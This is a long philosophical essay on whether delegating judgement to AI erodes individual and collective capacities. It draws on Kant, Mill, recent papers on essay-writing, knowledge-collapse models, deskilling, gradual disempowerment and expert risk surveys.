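Immanuel Kant would have disapproved of someone who let a machine think for her. His essay "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784) defines enlightenment as people's escape from an immaturity they have brought on themselves, and immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. His German word for immaturity, *Unmündigkeit*, also means the legal condition of a child who needs a guardian to act for him. A child isn't to blame for this condition, but Kant calls an adult's immaturity self-incurred when she has the understanding and lacks the resolve and courage to use it.

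Kant's examples of relying on others' judgement are a book that replaces a reader's own understanding, a pastor who acts as his conscience, and a physician who decides what he should eat. Kant remarks that people who can pay need not think. A chatbot subscription now provides all three services. Kant wrote books himself, so he presumably did not object to reading them. A patient who asks why she should eat less salt, and thinks about the answer, is still using her own understanding.

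Kant blamed people's failure to think for themselves on laziness and cowardice, but also on guardians who warn them how dangerous it is to walk alone, when they would learn after a few falls. Since few people escape this dependence by their own efforts, he asked rulers to let anyone publish arguments for the reading public to judge. He still expected an officer on duty to obey orders and a clergyman to teach his church's creed, but he thought both should be free to criticise these things in print. By the same reasoning, a judge could follow her court's risk score and then publish an article against it.

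Kant's complaint about guardians who think for others is much weaker if the machine's advice is honest and excellent. He can still object that a capable adult was too afraid or too lazy to think, but "What Is Enlightenment?" doesn't fully explain why that matters when the advice is good.

### Mill and the plan of life

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who let the world choose their plan of life need only the ability to imitate, as apes do. Someone who chooses her own plan has to observe, foresee consequences, gather information and decide, and then have the firmness to keep to her decision. Mill thought these abilities, like muscles, grow stronger only with use.

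Mill also considered a case almost exactly like the 19-year-old's, in which other people steer a man onto a good path and keep him out of harm's way without his using any of these abilities. He asked what such a man would be worth as a human being, since it matters what people do and also "what manner of men they are that do it".

Mill asked his readers to imagine machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for these machines, even though the people of his day fell far short of what they could become. The work people produce therefore can't be all that makes them valuable.

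Mill compares a world of people with one in which automatons have replaced them. A woman who takes a chatbot's advice about her career has not been replaced, and she still has her friends, her patients and her opinions. To show that she has lost something, Mill also needs his claim that choosing is a large part of what makes a life go well.

Mill defends that claim partly by its results. People usually know their own circumstances best, and when they live in different ways, others can see which ways work. The first point would no longer hold if a machine knew the young woman's circumstances better than she did. But Mill also says that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", which is surprising from a utilitarian. He can make this consistent with utilitarianism by counting choosing as part of happiness, and he more or less does so when he calls individuality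 one of the elements of well-being.

### A duty to write one's own essays

The most detailed recent dispute is about a smaller decision, whether a student may have ChatGPT write her essay. In *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) argue that she shouldn't if the essay requires her to weigh reasons for and against a substantial claim, such as that eating meat is wrong.

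Aylsworth and Castro find most of the usual reasons for students to write without ChatGPT inadequate. Using it is cheating only if the university forbids it, and the university could change its rules. A student may lose the ability to write unaided, but people have lost other abilities, such as finding their way without satellite navigation, with little regret. Teachers also say that writing is thinking. Aylsworth and Castro accept this, but a student can still ask why this kind of thinking matters. They want to identify a value for which it no longer makes sense to ask "why?".

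They find it in Kant's formula of humanity, which tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here is the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. The argument runs:

1. People have a duty to cultivate their humanity, because it is valuable for its own sake.
2. Anyone with a duty to cultivate something ought to take a good and unique chance to do so, unless she has a good reason not to.
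3. An essay in the humanities gives a student such a chance.
4. So she ought to write it herself.

In support of the first premise, Aylsworth and Castro point out that anybody who argues against valuing humanity has to give reasons, and in doing so uses and endorses the capacity she is attacking. They also borrow an example from the philosopher James Griffin, who would refuse to let a benevolent despot make all his decisions, even if somebody proved to him that he would be much happier, because he wants to remain his own master.

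The second premise allows people some latitude, since nobody can take every chance to improve themselves. David Velleman's example of a swimmer shows the limit of that latitude. The swimmer has resolved to swim two mornings a week. On one of those mornings, his alarm has gone off, the pool is open, and he has nothing better to do. If "I don't feel like it" is a good enough reason to stay in bed, he was never committed to swimming.

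The third premise depends on the student's stage of life. She has just gained the legal right to make major decisions about her future. Writing an essay on Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* might change what she eats, and an expert will tell her where her reasoning is weak. She is practising how to decide which goals are worth having, and she may never again have so much time and help to do so.

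Aylsworth and Castro apply this only to well-designed assignments that a teacher reads and comments on. They don't object to spellcheckers, or to a lecturer using ChatGPT to write up a conference trip for her expenses claim. But they would ban chatbots from some assignments, even for rephrasing an awkward sentence, because a student who starts with small corrections can easily fool herself about how much of the work is hers.

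### How far Sticker's objections succeed

Sticker (2026), in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, raises two problems for this argument and proposes a different Kantian approach to AI. Aylsworth and Castro (2026), in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, treat all three points as objections and defend their original argument.

Sticker objects that the argument uses "humanity" in two senses. The stated meaning is governing oneself, but the proof of its value relies on reasoning in general. Someone who argues that humanity is worthless is considering a theoretical question and needn't be deciding how to live. The proof would then show only that people can't avoid valuing reasoning. Aylsworth and Castro could answer that a question about what is worth valuing is never purely theoretical. But relying on an ability doesn't commit anyone to valuing it for its own sake. Someone who argues in English that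 English is a worthless language, for example, shows only that she finds it useful.

So this objection succeeds against the proof, but the conclusion may still be true. Sticker himself suggests that Aylsworth and Castro drop the proof and maintain that governing oneself is valuable. Readers who share Griffin's reaction to the despot will probably agree.

He also thinks the argument implies an absurd duty. If a student wrongs herself by skipping one essay, she must wrong herself more seriously by skipping a humanities degree, yet nobody thinks medical students wrong themselves this way. If instead other activities develop the same capacity equally well, she could have ChatGPT write her essay and make up for it by studying mathematics or seeing her friends.

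The absurd duty doesn't follow, because the second premise excuses anyone who has a good reason, and wanting to be a doctor is a good reason to study medicine. A student who is already on the course and doesn't feel like writing has no such excuse. Sticker's point about other activities is a stronger objection, because Aylsworth and Castro accept that oral exams and discussions could serve the same purpose as essays. A student who argues about ethics in seminars every week, and delegates one essay so that she can do another properly, hasn't obviously neglected her humanity. Their argument supports a duty to do a fair amount of this thinking while at university, which is weaker than a duty to write every assigned essay.

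Sticker's own proposal concerns how using AI affects other people. Workers in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria have earned as little as $1.50 an hour for reviewing traumatic material to refine AI models. Authors who accused Anthropic of stealing their books won a settlement of $1.5 billion. People who use AI may benefit from such treatment, and may help deprive writers of the chance to earn a living on their own terms.

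Sticker's concerns are good reasons to care where a chatbot came from, but they don't count against Aylsworth and Castro, since a person can wrong others and neglect herself at the same time. Sticker allows that duties to oneself may be a further reason not to use AI for essays. His concerns also apply equally to a user who weighs every answer and one who copies it, so they can't explain what the copier loses.

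### Mudd on the output standard

Sasha Mudd considers the institutions that mark the student's work. In "Beyond Technocentrism" (2026), published in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, she criticises what she calls the output standard, the practice of judging thinking only by the quality of what it produces. SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) describes her argument.

Engineers usually measure machine intelligence by how well a system achieves its goals. Mudd thinks this is harmless in engineering but causes trouble when people take it for a complete account of intelligence and reorganise schools and workplaces to match. A university might first set benchmarks for essays, then come to describe its courses by their pass rates. Once a machine can write essays as good as the students', teaching students to write them looks like a waste of money. The university can't tell from its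 figures that anything is missing, because it measures only essays and pass rates.

Mudd's alternative is to recognise the formative value of thinking, meaning its effect on the person who thinks. She holds that the ability to judge becomes a person's own only through exercise, and that it develops as they give reasons and answer criticism. Long practice also forms character, she argues, including habits of attention and a tolerance for being wrong. A machine's essay can therefore be as good as a student's and still not be a substitute for it, because the student develops judgement by writing.

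The trials with pupils support her claim about exercise, since those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse in the exam. Her claim about criticism has weaker support. SmarterArticles cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 70 senior executives, in which 43 per cent reported fewer constructive debates in their organisations. These are executives' impressions, which can't show that AI was the cause. The learning trials are even weaker evidence about character, because they mostly measured test scores rather than whether anybody became readier to admit a mistake.

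Mudd's argument works well against a university that values only the essays students produce, but less well against someone who also values what writing does for students, because a more capable student is also a result. Mudd would answer that practising is part of what is good about learning, not just a means to it. One way to test this is to imagine a pill that gave students the same abilities and character as three years of writing. If the pill would be just as good, the value of writing lies in its results. Mudd would presumably say that abilities from a pill wouldn't fully belong to the student. Universities don't have to settle this, since no such pill exists and students still have to practise.

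### The case for caring only about results

Instrumentalists value judgement for what it brings about, such as true beliefs and good decisions. On this view the nurse has lost nothing, because she wanted a working life that suited her and she has one.

People already take this attitude to most of their thinking. Nobody admires a traveller for working out the train times herself when a correct timetable is hanging on the wall. Working things out takes time, and people make mistakes. If the young woman had chosen the bakery and been miserable there for ten years, few of her friends would have congratulated her on choosing for herself.

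Instrumentalists can also explain why delegation feels like a loss. Aylsworth and Castro suggest that mastering difficult material may seem valuable for its own sake only because it is so often useful. The same may be true of governing oneself. Those who let others run their lives have often been exploited or neglected, so people have good cause to recoil even from Griffin's benevolent despot. But because that reaction comes from experience with bad despots, it is poor evidence about whether a good one's rule would be a loss.

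Some philosophers reply that how people reach a result matters too. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, proposes an ethics for AI that gives weight to procedures and participation as well as outcomes. Suppose a government cancelled an election because a perfectly accurate poll had already shown who would win. The same party would take office, but most voters would feel cheated. The example isn't decisive, because an instrumentalist can attribute that reaction to fear of what the government might do next, but it suggests that people care about who makes a decision as well as what the decision is.

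Philosophers have had the same disagreement about their own work. A reader commenting on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) argues that even if the aim of philosophy is to accumulate important truths, it doesn't follow that philosophers should leave some of the work to language models, because understanding something through one's own effort, or with other people, may be worth more than the time saved. This is plausible for a philosopher who loves the work, but less persuasive when a patient is waiting for a diagnosis.

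The debunking argument weakens the intuition about the despot but doesn't refute it. People also have practical reasons for liking health and company, but that doesn't show that these are good only as means to something else. The instrumentalist has to treat something as good without further justification too, such as happiness. Mill thought nobody could prove an ultimate value, and he was probably right.

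The value of deciding for oneself is therefore plausible but unproven. It also seems to depend on the decision, mattering a lot when someone chooses how to live and hardly at all when she looks up a train. Aylsworth and Castro make a stronger claim, that humanity ranks above any amount of pleasure. If that means a person should always prefer her own choice to a better one, the example of ten miserable years in a bakery makes it hard to believe.

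### Whether the ideal suits only an educated few

Kant wrote for people who read periodicals and asked for the freedom to publish. He later argued against giving the vote to servants, many hired workers and all women, partly because they depended on others for a living. *Kant in the 21st Century* finds his account of work and freedom useful for thinking about AI, but also examines the assumptions that weaken it. Mill expected new ideas to come from a few original people.

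The charge of elitism has some force. A cleaner with two jobs may have no free afternoon to reflect on her plan of life. If a chatbot explains a letter about her housing benefit and drafts a reply, it gives her more control over her life than an essay on free will would. Kant's talk of laziness and cowardice is also unfair to many students. Aylsworth and Castro acknowledge that some use ChatGPT because they are under immense pressure to get good grades and fear poverty if they don't.

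Aylsworth and Castro reply that the ideal is for everyone. They would extend their argument to community colleges and high schools, because every rational agent has a right to develop the capacity to reflect. But a student has the duty only if a teacher sets a worthwhile essay and comments on it carefully. Teachers with too many students can't do this, so the duty is weakest in the schools with the least money. Aylsworth and Castro accept that administrators and legislators therefore have duties too. If only well-off students get this training, that is a good reason to offer it more widely rather than tell everyone else that they don't need it.

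### Delegation as a free choice

The 19-year-old might also object that she did make a decision. She knew that she was torn and that the AI had a good record, so she chose to rely on it. Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to try to change them in light of higher-order values. If she reflects on her reliance on the AI and approves of it, she is acting autonomously in this sense, much as a nun may be when she takes a vow of obedience.

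Delegation can also free people for things they care about more. Aylsworth and Castro grant that technology often helps people set and pursue their own goals by relieving them of tedious work and giving them information. But it is hard to say which work is merely tedious. Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026) suggests asking what a text is for. People write some texts to claim authority over an idea, and others to form a bond or open their soul to another human being. AI suits some of these purposes better than others. A birthday poem for a grandmother is a borderline case, partly because social norms about such things may change.

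A free choice to delegate can still go too far. Mill held that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to end it. The young woman who asks an AI about one career does not give up her freedom in this way, provided she can change her mind in her second year of training. Letting the AI make all her decisions from then on would be much closer to life under Griffin's despot. To reverse a decision, she also has to notice that it is going badly, so she needs some judgement of her own even if she values that judgement only for its results. Paul Schofield adds that a person who lets her abilities decline may wrong her future self, who could not have agreed to it.

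The defence also assumes that she chose to delegate. Someone who opens a chatbot out of habit and acts on its answer before asking herself what she wants hasn't made that choice. The software engineering students described giving up their judgement only in group discussions, which suggests that people can easily do this without noticing.

### What people want to keep doing themselves

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before which activities they would hand over to an AI agent, a system that can carry out multi-step tasks. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each participant judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, giving about 2,600 judgements in total, or about 58 per scenario.

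People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than matters of physical health, mental health and professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money, but less when they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no difference once the researchers had allowed for the other factors. In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or had the final say.

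Employees seem to feel similarly. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations and found that workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

These answers suggest that people don't only want useful results, since they cared about fulfilment as well as savings. But the answers don't show that people are right to want fulfilment. Even if a judge finds bail hearings deeply fulfilling, the defendant still has a claim to the more accurate prediction. People's willingness to hand over communication also doesn't show that nothing would be lost, since it may be sensible to have a machine write to an airline but a mistake to have it write to a grieving friend.

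The answers also concern imaginary cases, and people who sincerely want the final say may seldom use it. In the experiments with Shaw and Nave's sabotaged assistant, people were free to reject any of its answers but still adopted most of the wrong ones.

More seriously, delegation can change what people want. In the survey, those who had already used AI for a task were keener to automate it. Perhaps AI had worked well for them, or perhaps people who like automation try it first. But they may also have stopped valuing what they no longer did themselves, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations. Kant thought people could grow fond of their immaturity. If he was right, people might say they were perfectly content in a society where everyone had handed over their decisions.

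Preferences matter more when little is at stake except a person's own enjoyment. If the nurse likes to bake her own bread at weekends, she doesn't need to show that it is better than the bread from her parents' shop.

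## How a whole society could lose the capacity

A society can keep a capacity that most of its members have lost. If everyone in a town stopped baking at home, the town would still have bread as long as the bakery stayed open. Societies divide up most of their knowledge in the same way. A patient relies on her doctor, who relies on chemists he has never met to test the drugs he prescribes. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it, though physicists as a group still knew the result.

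This division of mental labour works only if experts make different mistakes, because otherwise they can't correct one another. People also have to keep finding things out and sharing them, experienced workers have to train new ones, and somebody has to keep paying for human experts when a machine is cheaper. AI could make any of these less likely.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 people estimate how many hospital beds a region will need next winter, and each estimate is typically off by 100 beds. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average is typically off by only about three beds. But people who rely on the same sources tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors of any two people correlate at $r$, then $N$ people are worth only

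$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

independent judges. With $r = 0.2$, the 1,000 people count as about five, and their average is typically off by 45 beds. Asking another million people would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$.

AI could therefore make every individual more accurate and the group less accurate. In an invented example, a forecasting tool cuts each person's typical error from 100 beds to 60 but raises the correlation between people's errors from 0.2 to 0.8, and the error of their average forecast grows from 45 beds to 54. People's errors were never independent, since they read the same newspapers and learned from the same textbooks, so the risk depends on whether AI makes those errors more alike.

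Using several different chatbots may not prevent this. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver.

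Experiments with people have found similar effects, mostly in creative work. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed brainstorming experiments in which some people could use ChatGPT. When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine of the people with ChatGPT independently called theirs the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals. When an AI suggested wording, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'.

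AI doesn't always make people's ideas more alike. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people a mixture of ideas from earlier participants and from an AI, then asked for their own. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection, although the individual ideas were no more creative. Go professionals also tried more new moves after superhuman programs appeared. People seem to produce more varied work when they treat a machine's idea as one of several, or study it and then play without the machine, than when they ask for a finished answer.

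Naming a toy takes little judgement, so the 2026 experiments on accepting answers are more relevant here. Shaw and Nave's sabotaged assistant misled different people on different problems, but a real chatbot is more likely to mislead everyone on the same ones. Suppose it did, and that 71.0 per cent of people solved a problem when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, as in their first experiment. If the chatbot were right half the time, sharing it would by itself make people's results correlate at about 0.16, so 1,000 people would count as about six independent people. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, they would count as about 15.

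In both cases the majority would be right exactly when the assistant was. A majority that is right nine times in ten may well be an improvement, since fewer than half of people solved a typical problem without the assistant's help. But voting would no longer help anybody find the one answer in ten that was wrong. In the Moscow experiment on moral dilemmas, people who heard an AI's reasons also stuck to its answers when they wrote down their own views, so private ballots might not restore the variety of opinion.

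Companies also train new models partly on what people write, and people then learn from those models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop mathematically and finds that if a model updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves what people learn across a broad range of circumstances. Models trained on local or specialised data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global model makes people worse informed about at least one thing. A hospital therefore has a reason to keep a specialised tool even when a general chatbot answers most questions better.

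### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

A programmer with a broken system needs to know how such systems work in general and what is specific to hers. Investigating the fault teaches her both. If she then posts an explanation on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, many strangers benefit, but she gains very little. She is therefore unlikely to consider those strangers when she decides whether to investigate the fault or ask an AI to fix it.

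Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model around this gap between private and public benefit. Each generation inherits a stock of general knowledge, $X$. Each person chooses how much effort, $e$, to put into learning, and an AI advises her about her own case with accuracy $\tau$. She increases her effort until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

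$$e^{\alpha - 1} = c\,G(X)\,g(s + \lambda e + \tau)$$

$G(X)$, which rises with $X$, is the chance that her general knowledge is accurate enough to use. The value of learning slightly more about her own case is $g$, which falls as she becomes better informed, whether from prior knowledge ($s$), her own effort ($\lambda e$) or the AI ($\tau$). The constant $c$ sets the size of the benefit, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the burden of effort rises. Better advice from the AI therefore reduces her effort, while a larger stock of general knowledge increases it.

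The next generation's stock is

$$X_{\text{next}} = \left[\Sigma^2 + \frac{1}{X + kE}\right]^{-1}$$

where $E$ is everyone's effort added together, $k$ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and $\Sigma^2$ is how much the world changes between generations. New diseases and new software make old knowledge less useful, so the stock shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

Knowledge can collapse if, when the stock is already very small, the effort people make shrinks faster than the effort needed to maintain it. At that point, the effort needed is proportional to $X^2$, where $X$ is the stock, and the effort people make is proportional to $X^{1/(2(\alpha-1))}$. If $\alpha$ is 1.2, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to 25 per cent of its former level and the effort people make to 18 per cent, so the stock keeps shrinking towards zero. If $\alpha$ is 2, the effort people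 make falls only to 71 per cent, and the stock recovers.

When $\alpha$ is below the threshold of 1.25, a society can settle at either a high level of general knowledge or none, and better AI makes it easier to end up with none. Once the AI is accurate enough, the high level is no longer possible, and every society in the model ends with no general knowledge, whatever it started with. People still get excellent advice about their own cases, but Acemoglu and colleagues assume that such advice is useless without general knowledge, as a list of symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

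Each person in the model who relies on the AI is better off at the time, but the loss falls on later generations. As the AI becomes more accurate, welfare therefore rises at first but can later fall. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, which would let public knowledge recover past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people discover would also help, and in the model they never do harm.

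The evidence that people are sharing less is fairly good. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to it. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But lower activity on these sites doesn't prove that people know less. Some of the solutions programmers used to post may now be in private conversations with chatbots, which the company running the chatbot can learn from but other programmers can't.

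*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to the model. The model divides knowledge into fixed types, assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, and depends on a quantity nobody has measured. People have raised similar alarms many times before, and the proposed remedy is politically unrealistic.

No one has measured how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. Near the point of collapse, an $\alpha$ below 1.25 means that a 1 per cent fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than 4 per cent, which is a very strong response. Children learn partly because schools make them, and many adults study subjects such as bird migration without expecting any reward. Total collapse therefore looks unlikely across a whole society, though effort could be that responsive in some fields. Even where it isn't, in the model better AI still lowers the level at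 which general knowledge settles.

The model's results also depend heavily on its assumption about AI. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI has helped scientists design new proteins, and they extend the model to include "synthetic data", information that machines generate without human effort. Knowledge then settles at a low level instead of zero, provided the machines' data can't fully replace what people find out. If it could, the stock of knowledge would be safe. Society might still lack people who could judge whether the machines were right, but the model doesn't cover that problem.

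Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model never overlap. In real life, older people who learned something before the machine arrived can pass it on, and Robbins argues that including them would change the model's main results about stability. They would slow any decline, but how long they could hold it off depends on whether younger people still get to work alongside them.

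### When beginners have nothing to practise on

Junior lawyers used to read thousands of documents, and junior bankers used to build spreadsheets. The work was dull, but they did it alongside more experienced people. Enrique Ide (2025) models firms that automate such work. Experts pass on much of what they know by working with novices, so a firm that stops hiring novices saves money now but leaves the industry with fewer experts later. Firms also have less reason to train novices because a rival may hire them away. Ide roughly estimates that automating entry-level work with AI could lower long-run annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points.

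The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) proposed an explanation of how a population could lose skills over many generations. His case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older Tasmanian sites, but both largely disappear from the record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived on the island, with a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders had.

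In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person available. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of those. Average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta z = -a + b\,(\ln N + 0.577)$$

where $N$ is the number of learners, $a$ is how hard the skill is to copy, and $b$ is how much learners' attempts vary. Skill holds steady when $N = e^{a/b - 0.577}$. If $a/b$ is 8, that takes about 1,700 learners. If it is 9, it takes about 4,600. A small population can therefore keep its simple skills while losing its difficult ones, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

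Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. Dwight Read (2006) argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment than on their numbers. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) questioned whether people really pick out and copy the most skilled person, and found little support for the theory in the archaeological record or in studies of living peoples. Tasmanians may also have had good reasons to give up fishing if other food gave them more energy for less work. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) did find that larger groups of players in a computer game were better at preserving a complex skill, but the largest group had only 16 members.

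The Tasmanian case is weak evidence, but the arithmetic may still apply to a profession. If automation cut the number of beginners from 5,000 to 1,000, a skill with an $a/b$ of 8 would stop improving and start to decline. But AI could also make the skill easier to copy, by recording experts at work or answering trainees' questions at any hour. If that reduced $a/b$ to 7, about 600 learners would be enough to sustain the skill. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and the trials of AI tutors suggest that this will vary with how the tutor gives help.

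The American nuclear weapons programme lost the ability to make one of its own materials. In the 1980s it produced a secret material for warheads, code-named Fogbank. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it found that it had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers eventually worked out how to make it again, but this took much longer than planned and cost tens of millions of dollars. One difficulty was that an impurity in the original ingredients had mattered, and the first workers hadn't known this. Societies can evidently recover a lost capacity if they notice the loss, have the money and still have people with related skills. Recovery would have been much harder for a country that had stopped training engineers altogether.

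### When each handover makes sense by itself

Employers may see all this coming and still be unable to prevent it. Suppose ten banks use the same AI to make loan decisions, and each employs people to check them. A bank that dismisses its checkers saves £3 million a year. But each time a bank does this, fewer people are left who could notice a fault in the shared software, which costs every bank £0.5 million a year. Any single bank therefore gains £2.5 million by dismissing its checkers, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each saves £3 million but loses £5 million, leaving it £2 million a year worse off.

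*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over this work, people lose leverage even if they keep their formal rights. These losses can reinforce one another. A company that needs few workers may use its money to lobby for weaker regulation, and a government funded by taxes from such companies has less reason to listen to voters. Over decades, people could lose their influence and be unable to regain it, without any machine seizing power.

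Oil provides a partial comparison. Some political scientists argue that governments with large oil revenues need less from their citizens and so become less answerable to them. Norway has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy, but it was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found the oil. This suggests the danger depends a good deal on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

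Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that extensive delegation could gradually reduce people's control, but argue that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why all of these safeguards would fail. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why they might weaken together, but don't show that they would.

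In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the competitive pressure itself, arguing that companies which control their AI badly often lose out. They cite Waymo, which has outlasted self-driving car rivals with worse safety records. This argument works well for failures that customers can see. But a bank whose staff no longer understand its lending software looks the same to customers as one whose staff do, at least until something goes wrong, so customers have little reason to leave.

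People could also use AI to protect their influence. An AI adviser could warn voters that a new law would reduce their power, and read a 900-page budget for them. That would help a great deal if the adviser served their interests. But voters who couldn't judge the advice would have no way to tell whether the adviser did, and would be relying on its makers.

### Decisions nobody can follow

For some philosophers, a government that relied heavily on algorithms would have a problem even if its decisions were good. John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

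1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it can understand the procedure and take part in it.
2. Governments increasingly rely on algorithms that people can't understand, and that leave them little part to play.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher partly modelled the argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund argues that even if some people know better, that doesn't give them a right to rule, because others could reasonably reject their claim to superior knowledge. Danaher considers both resisting algorithmic systems and accommodating them by giving people better tools to understand the algorithms. He doubts either would fully work, because the systems are useful and the tools may be as hard to follow as the algorithms.

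Peter Königs disputes the argument, and a comparison with existing governments gives him some support. Few citizens can follow how their tax authority works out a complicated bill, and hardly anyone takes part in setting interest rates. If legitimacy required every citizen to understand every procedure, no modern state would be legitimate. A published formula such as the Public Safety Assessment is in some ways easier to inspect than a judge's intuition. The first premise therefore has to be weaker, perhaps requiring only that citizens can get an explanation and a remedy when they need one. The objection then applies to only some uses of algorithms, and the threat to legitimacy grows as fewer people can explain or challenge a decision.

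### The comparison with elected representatives

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Kai Yao, 2026) compares delegating to AI with delegating lawmaking to representatives. Citizens who delegate lawmaking remain self-governing because journalists, opposition parties, courts and associations can find out what the representatives are doing, criticise it, and organise to replace them. If citizens lost all capacity to do these things, elections might continue, but the country would be a democracy only in name. By the same reasoning, people can delegate a great deal to AI as long as enough of them can understand what it does, criticise it, replace it and revise the arrangement.

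Yao calls the failure of this test "capacity dissolution". Essays, diagnoses and official decisions are still produced, but the people responsible for them can no longer explain, challenge or correct them. This differs from deskilling. A doctor who stops calculating doses by hand may lose that skill but still notice when a dose looks dangerous. Conversely, a society could keep a few fully skilled experts while most people affected by a system have no practical way to get anyone to explain its decisions.

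Yao sets aside AI's errors and imagines a system that performs any task perfectly once people have specified the goal. Such a system still couldn't settle which goals it ought to serve or who should answer for the result. Yao therefore identifies five capacities that people would still need: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or redesigning a system, and taking part in the practices through which people learn to judge. Not everyone needs all five. Some people can build the systems while others interpret them, but those affected have to be able to challenge the result.

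A county that uses the Public Safety Assessment could pass this test. The assessment's factors are public, a defence lawyer can argue that they miss something about her client, and the local committee can rewrite the release matrix. The county would be closer to failing if no lawyer ever challenged a score, or if no judge remembered how to decide without one. A judge who privately asked a chatbot whether to detain someone would do worse, because neither the lawyer nor an appeal court would know there was anything to challenge.

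The comparison has a weakness, since voters can dismiss a government in a day and have another ready to take over. Replacing an AI system that thousands of offices depend on could take years, and the replacement might have much the same faults. Yao also doesn't say how many people are "enough", or how anyone would count them. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure any real loss, but it does explain why the loss would be easy to miss. The first signs look like improvement, because schools receive cleaner essays and agencies decide cases faster. Meanwhile, each successful handover gives people one less chance to practise questioning the system.

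### How experts rate the risk

No one can yet observe whether a society is losing this capacity, so researchers have asked experts what they expect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants included academics, government policymakers and specialists at the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

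One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people handing key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It mentions people feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 127 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in this one.

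For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

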